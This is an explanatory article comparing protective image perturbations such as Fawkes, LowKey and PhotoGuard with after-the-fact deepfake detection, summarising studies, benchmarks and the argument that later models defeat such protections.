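# Protecting images before AI can misuse them, compared with detecting fakes afterwards

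## Stopping misuse before generation or after it

Generative image models can alter a photograph of a real person, place that person in a scene that never happened, or produce new pictures in the style of a living artist. Researchers have developed two broad technical responses. Proactive defence changes a picture before its owner publishes it, so that it is harder to misuse with a generator (any model that produces or edits images). The change is usually a protective perturbation, a small computed adjustment to the pixels that disrupts a model but that people hardly notice. Passive detection leaves pictures unchanged and uses a classifier afterwards to estimate whether a suspect image is real or generated.

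### One portrait, from camera to removal

Suppose a woman posts a photo of herself on a social network. *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective perturbations (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), follows such a photo through the automated systems that may process it. A face recognition service may index her face and link it to her name. A scraper, a program that collects images from the web in bulk, may add the photo to a training set. An image generator may produce a picture of her somewhere she has never been. Once copies circulate, she may need to prove where the original came from.

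An image's owner loses control of the file when she posts it, so she has to add any protective perturbation before then. Most tools do this on her own device just before upload, although Zhang and colleagues describe one method, CamPro, that obscures identity in the camera sensor before the device stores any image. The platform then resizes and recompresses the file, which can weaken the perturbation before a misuser gets it. The misuser chooses the model and can process the image before feeding it in. The survey calls this a "first-mover disadvantage" because the owner commits to one signal and everyone who comes later can respond to it.

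Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection for Generalizable Defense Against Facial Manipulations*, assume that the misuser has only the protected version of an image. Someone who finds an untouched copy in an old album or on a friend's account can use that instead, which makes the protection on the new upload irrelevant.

Whether a third party can intervene during generation depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts an image editor can refuse requests and mark its outputs. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) point out in *VETO* that anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight editor and run it on a private computer without these checks. They argue that image owners therefore need protection that does not depend on whoever operates the model.

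Detection begins after the fake has been made. A platform can scan uploads, and a journalist can check a picture before printing it, but both often have only the circulated image, without the prompt or model that produced it. Zhang and colleagues expect signals at this stage to lead to a label, a notice to the creator or a human review more often than an automatic verdict. Removal comes last and is limited to the copies that somebody has found.

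Surveys differ in which defences they call "proactive". *A Survey of Defenses against AI-generated Visual Media* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) classes detection as passive and both disruption and watermarking as proactive. *A Survey on Proactive Deepfake Defense* (Nguyen-Le, Tran and colleagues, 2025) also groups disruption with watermarking. *Proactive Schemes* (Asnani, Yin and Liu, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any method that adds a signal to its input, including proof of ownership and techniques for improving a model's accuracy. However, a watermark that states where an image came from does not stop an edit, but provides evidence afterwards. Here, "proactive defence" means disruption only, and "provenance mark" means a watermark or signed record that people read later. Similar perturbations exist for voice recordings, as *Challenges in Protection against Deepfakes in Speech*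 (Pal, Juvela and colleagues) describes, and for photographs that a misuser might animate into video.

### Editing, fine-tuning and bulk training

What a perturbation has to achieve depends on which of three kinds of misuse it is meant to prevent. In editing, the misuser gives a trained model one photograph and an instruction, such as to change the clothes or the background, and the model's parameters stay fixed. Face swapping also belongs in this category, but it takes two pictures, a source that supplies the identity and a target that supplies the pose and lighting. Protection is normally applied to the source.

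Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a few images. *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how DreamBooth, a popular technique, learns one subject from a handful of pictures. The subject can be a person's face, a cartoon character or a painter's style. Afterwards, a misuser can produce new images of it from a text prompt, without supplying another photograph. A perturbation against fine-tuning has to spoil what the model learns, even as the model's parameters change.

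Bulk training builds a model from a very large scraped collection, of which any one person's pictures are a tiny part. Researchers call pictures altered to resist this training "unlearnable examples". Some contain a shortcut, an irrelevant pattern that a network learns more easily than the real content. The network then does well on the protected pictures but badly on ordinary ones, which lack the pattern.

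A defence against one of these misuses may do little against another. Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Copying As Defense* that "protecting an image" has no single meaning, because what should fail depends on what the misuser wants to keep or change. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) treats direct editing as a greater risk than fine-tuning because it takes little coding knowledge and modest computing power, though fine-tuning gives better imitations for more effort. With one picture and a one-sentence prompt, direct editing can now do much of what once required a small training run. According to Grebe and colleagues, current editors can lift a person out of a single photo and build a new scene around them without fine-tuning.

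### How a latent diffusion model works

Many of these protections target latent diffusion models, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) to save computing power. Most of the data in a digital image describes detail that people cannot perceive, so these models do their most demanding computation on a compressed version of the image.

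The encoder compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent. If it shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a photo of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells.

The denoiser works on that grid. Developers train it by adding random noise to a latent, having it predict the noise, and adjusting it to reduce its squared error. They repeat this with many images and noise levels. To make a new picture, the trained denoiser starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the text prompt. The decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

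When someone edits a photograph, the encoder first converts it into a latent, which the denoiser then works from. A perturbation that shifts the latent therefore affects everything that follows. PhotoGuard, an early protection against editing, has a version that pushes the latent of the protected photo towards that of a plain grey image, leaving little information about the person for the denoiser to use. Deng and colleagues report that several studies found the encoder easier to disrupt than the denoiser. Targeting the encoder also takes less computation, because the calculation need not run through all the denoising steps. The same survey cites work in which diffusion models that operate directly on pixels, with no encoder, were robust to perturbations. Much of the protection therefore depends on the encoder, which a later model may not have.

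Newer editors use a different denoiser, a transformer, which cuts its inputs into small pieces called tokens and uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each token draws on the others. It processes the photo, the instruction and the emerging picture together. Abdel Magid and colleagues compute perturbations that concentrate attention on the supplied photo, so that the editor tends to copy it and neglect the instruction. Across their tests, the share of successful edits fell from 81.4% on unprotected pictures to 24.0% on protected ones. This is a large drop, but about one edit in four still worked, and the researchers designed the perturbations with access to the editors' internals.

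### The perturbation objective

Most methods for computing a perturbation solve some version of one problem. Li and colleagues state it for face manipulation, and Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation*, give a more general form. In simplified notation it reads:

maximise L(G(x), G(x + d)), while the size of d ≤ e

Here x is the original picture, written as a list of pixel values. The perturbation d lists a small change for each value, and x + d is the picture the owner publishes. G is the generator, so G(x) is what a misuser would get from the unprotected photo and G(x + d) is what they get from the protected one. L measures how far apart those two outputs are. The limit e on the size of d keeps the change hard to see. "Size" usually means the largest change to any single pixel value. Grebe and colleagues test limits from 4 to 32 on the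 common scale from 0 to 255. A higher limit generally disrupts the generator's output more but makes the change to the picture easier to see.

In a toy example of the mechanism, a picture has four grey pixels with the values 100, 120, 90 and 110. The "generator" multiplies them by 1, −2, 1.5 and −0.5 and adds the results, giving an output of 100 − 240 + 135 − 55 = −60. L is the plain difference between two outputs, and e is 2.

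Brightening every pixel by 2 leaves the output at −60, so L is 0. If each change instead has the same sign as its pixel's multiplier, d = (2, −2, 2, −2). The pixels become 102, 118, 92 and 108, the output becomes −50, and L is 10. Each pixel still changes by only 2, but the effects on the output no longer cancel out.

The effect grows with the size of the picture. If the same four multipliers repeat across 512 by 512 grey pixels, the matched perturbation shifts the sum by 655,360, while noise that adds or subtracts 2 at random typically shifts it by about 1,400. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used this effect to explain why tiny changes can mislead a model. The limit on each pixel stays the same, but the combined effect on the output can grow in proportion to the number of pixels. In a worked example from *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*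 (2023), changing each input value by 0.5 raises a simple classifier's confidence in a class from 12% to 82%. The same survey notes that researchers still disagree about why tiny changes mislead real networks, which are far from simple sums.

Nobody can read the multipliers directly from a real generator, so the software calculates which direction of change in each pixel would raise L. It takes a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds e, and repeats the process, often a hundred times or more per picture.

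A large L does not guarantee the protection the owner wants. Baek and colleagues distinguish three ways an output can fail. The edit may not come out as intended, the face may no longer match the person, or the picture may be visibly damaged. They found that measures of image difference and identity often give conflicting results. A swapped face can differ greatly from the unprotected result, pixel by pixel, and still be recognisable. Choosing L therefore means choosing which harm to prevent. Some methods try to ruin the output, while others, such as the copying defence, try to make the editor return the original almost unchanged.

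### Surrogate models and transfer

The objective's practical weakness is that it contains the generator G, and the owner seldom knows which generator a misuser will choose. In a white-box setting, the protector has full access to the target model and can calculate the best direction to change each pixel. In a black-box setting, the protector lacks that access and usually computes the perturbation on a surrogate model that stands in for the unknown target. Transfer is the extent to which the perturbation also works on the target.

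Zhang and colleagues explain that networks rely on faint statistical features that human vision discards, and that a perturbation made with one model often misleads another, independently trained model, so some transfer is to be expected. The amount varies, however, and the survey warns readers to check what each study tested. Success on a second version of the same model is much weaker evidence than success on an unrelated design. People who study attacks regard the white-box test as the most demanding because it gives the attacker every advantage. It is the least demanding test for image protection, so a good white-box result is the weakest evidence that the protection will work in ordinary use.

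Some methods avoid using a surrogate. Li and colleagues estimate how to perturb an image by sending slightly different versions to a closed model and comparing the outputs. *MIRAGE* (2026) instead targets the safety filter that commercial editors run before generation. Its perturbation makes the filter treat an innocent photo as a violation, so the service refuses to edit it, whatever the instruction. The reported success rate is above 88% on several commercial systems. This would not work against an open-weight editor without a filter, which is the case that worries Grebe and colleagues most.

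Protection can also expire. A picture already online keeps the perturbation it had when its owner posted it, and a new model can make that perturbation ineffective, as happened with early tools against face recognition.

### What a detector reports

Developers usually train a detector on real and generated images so that it learns to pick out traces of the generating process. Deng and colleagues describe one such trace, the regular patterns that many generators leave in the fine detail when they enlarge a small grid into a full picture. Generated images also lack the noise that a camera's sensor and circuitry add.

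A detector outputs a score, commonly between 0 and 1, with higher scores indicating more strongly that the image is generated. Someone has to choose a threshold above which the system labels an image as fake. A false positive is a real image that the detector labels as generated, and a false negative is a generated image that it misses. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also mislabels more real images, and raising it does the reverse. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) notes that the customary threshold of 0.5 is often a poor choice. A newsroom may accept more false positives so that it misses fewer fakes, while someone who judges the authenticity of art may need very few false positives, because each one labels a human artist's work as machine-made.

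An operator can also fix the false positive rate in advance. The procedure in *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) scores 5,000 real images and sets the threshold at the 4,751st-lowest score, so 249 of them, or about 5%, fall above it. The rate carries over to new images only if they resemble those 5,000. Actual rates vary widely. At one fixed threshold, the detectors in *REALIS* (2026) flagged from under 1% to 59% of real images. In *LAION-Mobile* (2026), the detector that best separated real from generated images still flagged 39% of real smartphone photos after recalibration.

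Even a 5% false positive rate produces many false alarms on a large platform. If users upload a million images in a day and 10,000 are generated, a detector that catches 90% of the fakes at that rate will flag 9,000 generated images and 49,500 real ones. About 85% of the flagged images would be real.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random fake higher than a random real image. Guessing gives 50%. AUC is useful for comparing detectors because it does not depend on a threshold, but for the same reason a platform cannot use it to predict how many of its users' real photos the detector will flag.

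### What each approach has in its favour

The main argument for prevention is that it can stop a fake from being made. Detection begins only after someone has made the fake and perhaps shared it, and Li and colleagues stress that it cannot undo the distress or reputational damage already caused. A perturbation that works does not require anyone to check the output, so it can work even when someone runs the generator on a private computer, where no platform would see the result. This is a serious advantage against harassment and blackmail, where sending the fake to a single recipient may be enough to cause harm.

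Li and colleagues also argue that better detectors push generators towards more convincing fakes. This is true, but protection can also be countered. Misusers can purify a protected picture, which means processing it so that the perturbation loses its effect. The owner is then worse placed than a detector's operator, who can retrain the detector later, because nobody can recall a picture that others have already copied.

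Detection has a much wider reach. It leaves originals untouched and requires nothing of the people in them, so it covers people who have never heard of protective tools, photos that friends posted years ago, and invented images that aren't based on a particular photograph. *All in One* (2026) raises two further objections to disruption: it may interfere with harmless uses of a picture, and it leaves too little evidence for anyone who later investigates a fake. The first could affect an owner who wants to retouch her own protected portrait with an AI editor.

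A platform or an owner can use both, but most people will have protected none of their images, so only detection will apply to them. Protection can interfere with detection. Deng and colleagues cite several studies in which perturbations meant to disrupt a generator also helped images get past detectors.

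## Fawkes and LowKey: face protections overtaken by newer models

Fawkes (2020) and LowKey (2021) are free tools that alter photos of people's faces before they post them. Their developers designed them to counter face recognition, not to stop a generator from editing or imitating a picture. They are still relevant to generators because researchers testing them first worked out why protective perturbations tend to stop working once a picture is online.

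### Teaching a recogniser the wrong face

A face recogniser contains a feature extractor, a network that turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers called features. Two photos of one person should have similar features. To identify someone on a street camera, the system computes the features of the new photo and looks for the nearest match among its named photos. Many of those named photos come from the web. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) cites Clearview AI, a company that had collected more than 3 billion online photos without people's knowledge.

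Fawkes alters the photos that such a company would collect. Suppose Alice wants to post some holiday pictures. Fawkes first picks another person whose features are very unlike hers. It then searches for a small change to each photo that moves its features towards that person's, while limiting the visible difference. People still see Alice in the pictures, but a recogniser trained on them associates her name with features that her real face does not have. When it later receives an unaltered photo of her, the features match a third person's more closely than those it learned for Alice, so it returns the third person's name.

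Alice does not know which extractor the company uses, so Fawkes computes the change on a surrogate model. Shan and colleagues reported that recognisers failed on at least 95% of unaltered photos in their main tests. They also tested commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ with pictures of a single co-author, using 50 altered ones for training and 32 unaltered ones for testing. With an ordinary surrogate, Amazon failed on only 34% of the test photos and Face++ on none. All three services failed on every test photo when the researchers used a surrogate that they had hardened against small perturbations.

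In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) tried to improve this transfer. LowKey pushes a photo's features as far as it can from the original's on four extractors at once. It does the same for a blurred copy, so that smoothing the picture does not remove the effect. The researchers protected 100 people in a large collection of celebrity photos, then gave Amazon's service new pictures of them. The service put the right name first for 93.7% of pictures when nobody was protected, 77.5% with Fawkes and 0.6% with LowKey. For Microsoft's service, the figures were 90.5%, 74.2% and 0.1%.

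Fawkes was therefore already weak in a larger test before any new model overtook it. LowKey was much stronger, but it leaves spots on the skin and changes its texture. When Cherepanova and colleagues made LowKey's changes to the photos fainter, the share of pictures for which Amazon's system included the right person in its 50 closest matches rose from 2.4% to 17.2%. On full-size photos, the share was 32.5% even at the strongest setting they tried.

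### The game, round by round

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr, 2021) describes the contest as a game between a user and a trainer, who builds the recogniser.

In the first round, Alice alters her photos with the best tool she has and posts them. The trainer scrapes them, stores them under her name and trains a recogniser on them. The recogniser is then tested on an unaltered photo of Alice. She wins the round if it gets her name wrong and the changes to her posted photos were too small to notice.

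In the second round, Alice may switch to a better tool, but it can only protect photos she has not yet posted. The trainer still has the old ones and can use any training method released since. Suppose that in round five someone releases a recogniser that resists the perturbations from rounds one to three. The trainer can train it on the photos from those rounds and ignore everything Alice has posted since, so she has lost regardless of what she does to her photos in round six.

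Defeating these protections retroactively works only if old photos still help identify people, which they can because faces change slowly. Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr cite research in which a recogniser trained on photos of people at age 20 still identified them at 30 with high accuracy.

A trainer can get around these protections in two ways. Fawkes and LowKey are public, so a trainer can run them on photos of other people and train an extractor to recognise both the altered and unaltered versions, without knowing how the tools work inside. Alternatively, a trainer who has never heard of Fawkes can keep scraping photos and switch to a better recogniser whenever one comes out. The new recogniser only has to resist the perturbations already fixed in the stored photos, not every possible perturbation.

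Alice usually has no access to the trainer's model, so she never learns whether the cloaking worked, and she may post pictures that she would otherwise have kept private. A later dispute over Glaze, a tool for artists, was about whether such risks make an imperfect tool worse than none. Popular accounts can also mislead users. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* tells readers that a system will not recognise them when it compares their cloaked images with photos it has learned from. Fawkes was built for the reverse situation, in which the system learns from the cloaked images and is then given an ordinary photo to identify.

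### Tests on 530 celebrities

Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr ran their experiments on FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 images of 530 celebrities. They chose one person at random as the user, altered all of that person's training photos and left the other 529 people's photos unchanged. They then tested whether the recogniser could identify the user in unaltered photos by finding the nearest match in the training set. They repeated this with 20 users and averaged the error rates, with a higher rate meaning better protection.

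The tools worked fairly well against WebFace, an older extractor. The recogniser misidentified 55% to 77% of protected users' photos, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for unprotected people. To simulate a trainer who adapts to the tools, the researchers then retrained the extractor on altered and unaltered photos of 265 other celebrities. Error rates fell to between 5% and 8% for both protected and unprotected people, according to *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a commentary on the experiment from ICLR Blogposts.

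To simulate a trainer who waits for newer models, the researchers kept the photos the same and changed the extractor. Version 1.0 of Fawkes caused a 100% error rate on the extractor it was computed against and also worked on several other established ones, but it failed against MagFace, a newer face recogniser. LowKey fooled MagFace but was much less effective against a version of CLIP, a general model from OpenAI that matches images with text. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on faces and then blended the new parameters with the original ones, which kept most of its resistance to altered images. This recogniser misidentified 16% of LowKey users' photos, compared with about 8% of ordinary photos, so LowKey users were still recognisable in 84% of their pictures.

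The code repository *FaceCure*, from ftramer, Tramèr's account on GitHub, gives results for one of the celebrities, which show the pattern more starkly than the averages do:

| Recogniser | Photos misidentified, Fawkes 1.0 | Photos misidentified, LowKey |
|---|---|---|
| Older extractor | 97% | 94% |
| Extractor that Fawkes 1.0 targets | 100% | not reported |
| MagFace | 0% | 100% |
| CLIP | not reported | 24% |
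| Older extractor, retrained on altered photos | 3% | 3% |

Each protection was defeated by a method that appeared less than a year later. Fawkes appeared in July 2020, and MagFace followed eight months later, in March 2021. LowKey appeared in January 2021, and the blending technique that made CLIP a good face recogniser followed later that year.

Not every failure happened because a protection expired, though. The original Fawkes, version 0.3, raised the error rate substantially only on WebFace, its own surrogate, so it had little protection to lose on other extractors. Version 1.0 came out in 2021, the same year as MagFace, so the eight months are counted from the first release, not from the version in the table.

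Another experiment by Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr shows more clearly how perturbations lose their effect over time. They computed perturbations against four image classifiers that were state of the art in 2015, then tested them on models from the following years. Each model had five guesses to name the object in a picture. The perturbations cut the accuracy of the original four from 93% to zero, but a different model from December 2015 still scored 36%, and one from October 2020 scored 86%. The rise was uneven, with a model from May 2018 scoring 79% and one from May 2019 only 61%. Accuracy still clearly trended upward, even though nobody had designed the later models to resist these perturbations.

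The face experiments may have helped the trainer by using photos from a curated collection and having only one person at a time use a protection tool. They also helped the person using the tool, because the images were already aligned and of a fixed size, so the perturbations did not have to survive whatever cropping and resizing an unknown system applies. Counting a face as recognized only when the right name came first helped the user too, since a police force could work from a list of 50 candidates.

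### Is it an arms race?

Shan and colleagues, who developed Fawkes, wrote that face recognisers would improve and that cloaking techniques would evolve to match them. A University of Chicago web page describes a "cat-and-mouse arms race" between the Fawkes team and Microsoft's face recognition service. Microsoft changed its system in a way that broke Fawkes, and the team updated the tool in response.

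Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr deny that this is an arms race, because updating Fawkes does not protect photos that have already been scraped. A trainer can apply Microsoft's new system to those older photos and learn to recognize the person from them. To test what happens when a user upgrades, they altered half of a person's photos with Fawkes 0.3 and half with 1.0. The error rate was 6% on an extractor that fails every time when all the photos are altered with 1.0, because the weakly protected half was enough to identify the person.

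Unprotected photos also weaken the defence. In the tests by Shan and colleagues, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of a user's training images were unaltered. They proposed that the user open a second account under another name and fill it with pictures altered to have the features of the user's real face, so that the recogniser confuses the two identities. This kept protection above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of the user's images were unaltered, but it assumed that the user knew the trainer's feature extractor. It also cannot help much if the trainer uses only photos posted before the first protective tools existed, and most adults who use social media have some. Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr argue that even a perfect tool would have come too late for these people.

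A platform could protect far more people than individual users can by altering every upload. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues suggest this use for a related method in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), where it cut a recogniser's accuracy on protected faces from 86% to 8%. But like an individual user, the platform would have to commit to one perturbation, and the researchers acknowledge that a scraper may already hold unaltered images collected earlier.

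Trainers might have a reason not to make their models resist perturbations, since models that do are often less accurate on ordinary pictures. Fowl and colleagues cite a case in which hardening an object classifier lowered its accuracy from 76% to 48%. No company would accept that loss to identify a handful of Fawkes users. Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr avoided it with a system that runs MagFace first and uses the more robust model only when MagFace finds no confident match. On ordinary photos, the system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone, and fewer than 2% of the photos needed the second model.

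The argument is strong for anyone whose photos a trainer already has, but weaker as a general claim. The trainer has an inherent advantage, but this does not guarantee that a recogniser able to resist a given perturbation will ever appear. The forecast that one will is based on a few tools and about half a dozen recognisers, and CLIP itself remains vulnerable to perturbations computed against it. Someone with no earlier pictures online who starts with a tool that current recognisers cannot handle is protected until one of them can. A better tool is worth having for such people, and developers and trainers may trade the lead for some time. According to ICLR Blogposts, the paper's reviewers were also reluctant to accept that its conclusion was final.

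### When the protected person moves second

The user has the advantage instead if they can alter the picture that the recogniser has to identify, because the trainer has already committed to a model and the user can look for a perturbation that fools it. Researchers call this evasion. Carlini (2022), a co-author of the paper on Fawkes and LowKey, uses logical notation in his slides to say that protecting posted photos requires adversarial examples that work for all models. Evasion requires much less, because the perturbation only has to work on the model in use and can be different for each model.

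Alice can rarely use this advantage, since she does not control the pictures a street camera takes. People have tried wearing the perturbation, as printed glasses or stickers on a hat. Shan and colleagues object that these accessories are conspicuous, require full access to the recogniser, and stop working when its operator updates it.

The second-mover argument also applies to tools such as PhotoGuard, which protect photos against AI editing. Image editing resembles evasion because the misuser feeds the protected photo itself to the model, but as with Fawkes, the misuser picks that model after Alice has posted the photo. How well PhotoGuard has worked against later image models is a separate question.

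A trainer who adapts to a protection tool relies on the tool perturbing strangers' photos in much the same way as Alice's. Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr suggest that a tool might prevent this by adding secret randomness for each user, so that learning to resist one person's perturbations would not help with another's. Fawkes already computes a different cloak for every photo, which its developers hoped would make cloaks hard to detect and remove, but this variation is not enough. A detector that had seen pictures of only 25 people found 99.8% of the altered photos of 20 others, with almost no false alarms. A trainer could use such a detector to discard altered photos and keep any clean ones, and the police could use it to single out people who try to avoid recognition.

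When the paper appeared, designing a tool with effective secret randomness was an open problem. Such a tool would stop only trainers who adapt to it. Secrecy doesn't hinder trainers who wait for newer models, because they never study the perturbations.

### What a delay is worth

A protection that will probably fail can still be useful while it lasts. In a university story republished by Innovation Toronto as *Designed by UChicago researchers, Fawkes software "cloaks" images to fool machines*, Ben Zhao, one of the developers of Fawkes, expected "short-term countermeasures" but thought such tools would keep a significant role in the long run. The story presents Fawkes as a way to make unauthorised recognition harder and more expensive. Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr see legislation as users' only hope. ICLR Blogposts agree that law is the better long-term answer, but argue that it moves slowly and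 that a technical stopgap would help in the meantime.

A simple calculation shows how long a stopgap might last. Suppose that each year there is a 30% chance that somebody publishes a model or method that defeats a given protection. The chance that it survives a number of years is 0.7 multiplied by itself that many times:

- after two years, 0.7² = 49%
- after five years, 0.7⁵ = about 17%
- after ten years, 0.7¹⁰ = about 3%

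The 30% yearly chance of defeat is only an illustration, since two tools are too few to estimate a rate from. If the chance were 10%, 59% of protections would survive five years and 35% would survive ten. The calculation covers only public defeats. A company may find a method earlier and keep it secret. Less skilled people who misuse images may never use a method that has been public for years.

One published method can defeat the protection on every photo altered with the same tool at once. Using several tools does not necessarily reduce the risk. If Alice has posted photos protected by three different tools, and the photos from any one of them would be enough to identify her once its protection fails, then all three tools must keep working. If each tool independently has a 30% chance of being defeated each year, the chance that all three last two years is about 12%, compared with 49% for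 a single tool.

The delay helps more when a picture quickly loses its use to a misuser, so faces are close to the worst case for a protection that expires. For a company that wants to recognise Alice over the next ten years, a portrait is almost as useful in the tenth year as in the first. If the protection had a 30% chance of being defeated at the end of each year, it would cover on average 3.2 of those ten years. A fake of a political candidate matters mostly before the vote, and a leaked illustration mostly before its official release. If a picture's usefulness halved every year, the same protection would cover about 77% of its total usefulness to the misuser, because most of that usefulness falls in the first two years.

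## Disrupting face editing and face swapping: seven defences tested on eight generators

Unlike Fawkes and LowKey, a related family of tools tries to stop a generator from editing a face or swapping it onto somebody else. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Defense* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) credits Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff with the first perturbations against facial deepfakes, in 2020. Face-editing models then changed one attribute of a portrait, such as hair colour, age or expression. Ruiz and colleagues computed a small change to the portrait that made such a model return a distorted picture. They identified blurring as a likely countermeasure and proposed a second version of the method to withstand it.

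They also counted a defence as successful if the mean squared error between the edited protected photo and the edited original, meaning the average squared difference between their pixels, was above 0.05. Researchers still use this threshold for attribute editing, but it is a poor measure of success for face swaps.

Dozens of variations followed, and their developers tested them on different generators with different measures. Proactive defence still lacked the shared benchmarks that detector research had by then. Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026) list 18 measures used in earlier studies. To compare methods fairly, they tested seven defences against the same eight generators. They presented the results at ICML, a large machine learning conference.

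### The defences and the generators

Five of the defences need full access to the generator:

- PGD follows the basic procedure of small steps and trimming, with nothing added.
- Disrupting is the method of Ruiz and colleagues. It blurs the picture while computing the perturbation, so that the result survives blur.
- DF-RAP does the same with an imitation of JPEG compression.
- Anti-Forgery changes the colours of a picture and leaves its brightness alone.
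- Latent Attack shifts the output of the generator's encoder, not the finished picture.

The other two, SCOL and NullSwap, work without access to the target. Each uses a trained network that redraws the photo in one pass and is meant to remove the features that software uses to identify the person.

Three of the generators (StarGAN, StyleCLIP and DiffAE) edit facial attributes, and the other five (SimSwap, pSp-mix, BlendFace, DiffSwap and DiffFace) swap faces. DiffAE, DiffSwap and DiffFace are diffusion models, which build a picture by repeatedly removing noise. The rest are autoencoders, which compress a picture and rebuild it, or generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained against a second network that learns to distinguish their output from real pictures.

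Baek and colleagues used celebrity portraits of 256 by 256 pixels and repeated the tests on two other collections of faces, with similar trends.

### Measuring whether the identity survived

The benchmark has four main measures. Mean squared error, called output error below, compares the two outputs pixel by pixel. LPIPS compares them using features from a trained network, which comes closer to human judgements of similarity. BRISQUE scores the visible damage in a single picture without comparing it to another. The fourth, which is new, concerns the face.

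It starts from an identity distance, L. L is 1 minus the similarity of the features that a face recogniser computes for two pictures, so it is 0 for identical features and around 1 for unrelated people. Earlier studies often reported such a distance directly. But generators distort faces even when nobody has protected the photo, and a plain distance credits the defence with that distortion too. The calibrated identity ratio corrects for it:

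identity ratio = 1 − L(x, G(x)) / L(x, G(x_protected))

Suppose a good face swapper produces a face at a distance of 0.30 from Alice's photo. When she protects the photo, the distance rises to 0.60, so the ratio is 1 − 0.30/0.60 = 0.5. A cruder swapper produces a face at a distance of 0.70 without protection and 0.77 with it, so the ratio is 1 − 0.70/0.77, or about 0.09. Judged by distance alone, the protection looks better against the crude swapper (0.77 against 0.60), but 0.70 of that 0.77 was there without protection. If protection makes the output more like Alice, the ratio counts as 0.

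The correction changes some rankings. On DiffAE, Latent Attack scored high on the older measure, mostly because it damaged the background. Its identity ratio was 0.01, compared with 0.38 for SCOL.

A ratio of 0.5 does not by itself mean that the swap has failed. In the example, Alice's similarity to the protected result is 0.40, which is the threshold between success and failure that Li and colleagues use in their 2026 paper on a method called AEGIS. The ratio also has a lower maximum on cruder generators. If unrelated faces are at a distance of about 1, no defence can score much above 0.3 against the crude swapper. The ratio is therefore better for comparing defences on one generator than for comparing generators.

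### Results on a known generator

The table gives results for three of the defences. PGD and Latent Attack had full access to each generator, and NullSwap had none.

| Generator | Output error, PGD | Output error, NullSwap | Identity ratio, PGD | Identity ratio, Latent Attack | Identity ratio, NullSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 1.372 | 0.005 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| StyleCLIP | 5.409 | 0.011 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
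| DiffAE (diffusion) | 0.119 | 0.005 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| SimSwap | 0.044 | 0.006 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| pSp-mix | 0.543 | 0.004 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| BlendFace | 0.059 | 0.002 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| DiffSwap (diffusion) | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| DiffFace (diffusion) | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

No defence was best on every generator. Anti-Forgery caused the largest output error on StarGAN, 1.62, but only 0.002 on DiffAE. Testing it only on StarGAN would have made it look excellent.

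The choice of measure matters just as much. On SimSwap, Latent Attack did not pass the 0.05 threshold on any picture, while PGD passed it on 33%. Yet Latent Attack had the highest identity ratio of the seven defences. A face swap leaves most of the target picture unchanged, so the wrong face can appear without much change to the average pixel. The same problem affects comparisons between papers. In the SimSwap test by Baek and colleagues, DF-RAP passed the pixel threshold on 3% of pictures. But Li and colleagues judged swaps by facial similarity and reported that DF-RAP protected 83.5% of another set of celebrity photos against the same generator.

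Identity scores can mislead in the other direction. NullSwap has an identity ratio of 0.50 on DiffAE with an output error of only 0.005, and Baek and colleagues take this as a case where pixel measures overlook real protection. But NullSwap's developers trained it to mislead face recognisers, and the identity ratio relies on a face recogniser, so part of the score may reflect the software's failure to match her face. The error corresponds to a typical difference of about 9 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, and an attribute edit returns the woman's own portrait with, say, different hair, so her friends would probably still recognise her. Nobody tested this with human viewers, whose judgement matters most for a victim of harassment.

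### What compression does

To imitate what happens to uploaded photos, Baek and colleagues also compressed and blurred the protected pictures. On SimSwap, the identity ratios changed as follows:

| Defence | Unprocessed | JPEG, quality 90 | JPEG, quality 70 | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Disrupting | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| DF-RAP | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
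| Anti-Forgery | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Latent Attack | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| SCOL | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| NullSwap | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Latent Attack, the white-box method that worked best on untouched pictures, gave almost no protection after ordinary compression. Anti-Forgery lost its effect even at JPEG quality 90, probably because it changes only colour, which JPEG stores more coarsely than brightness.

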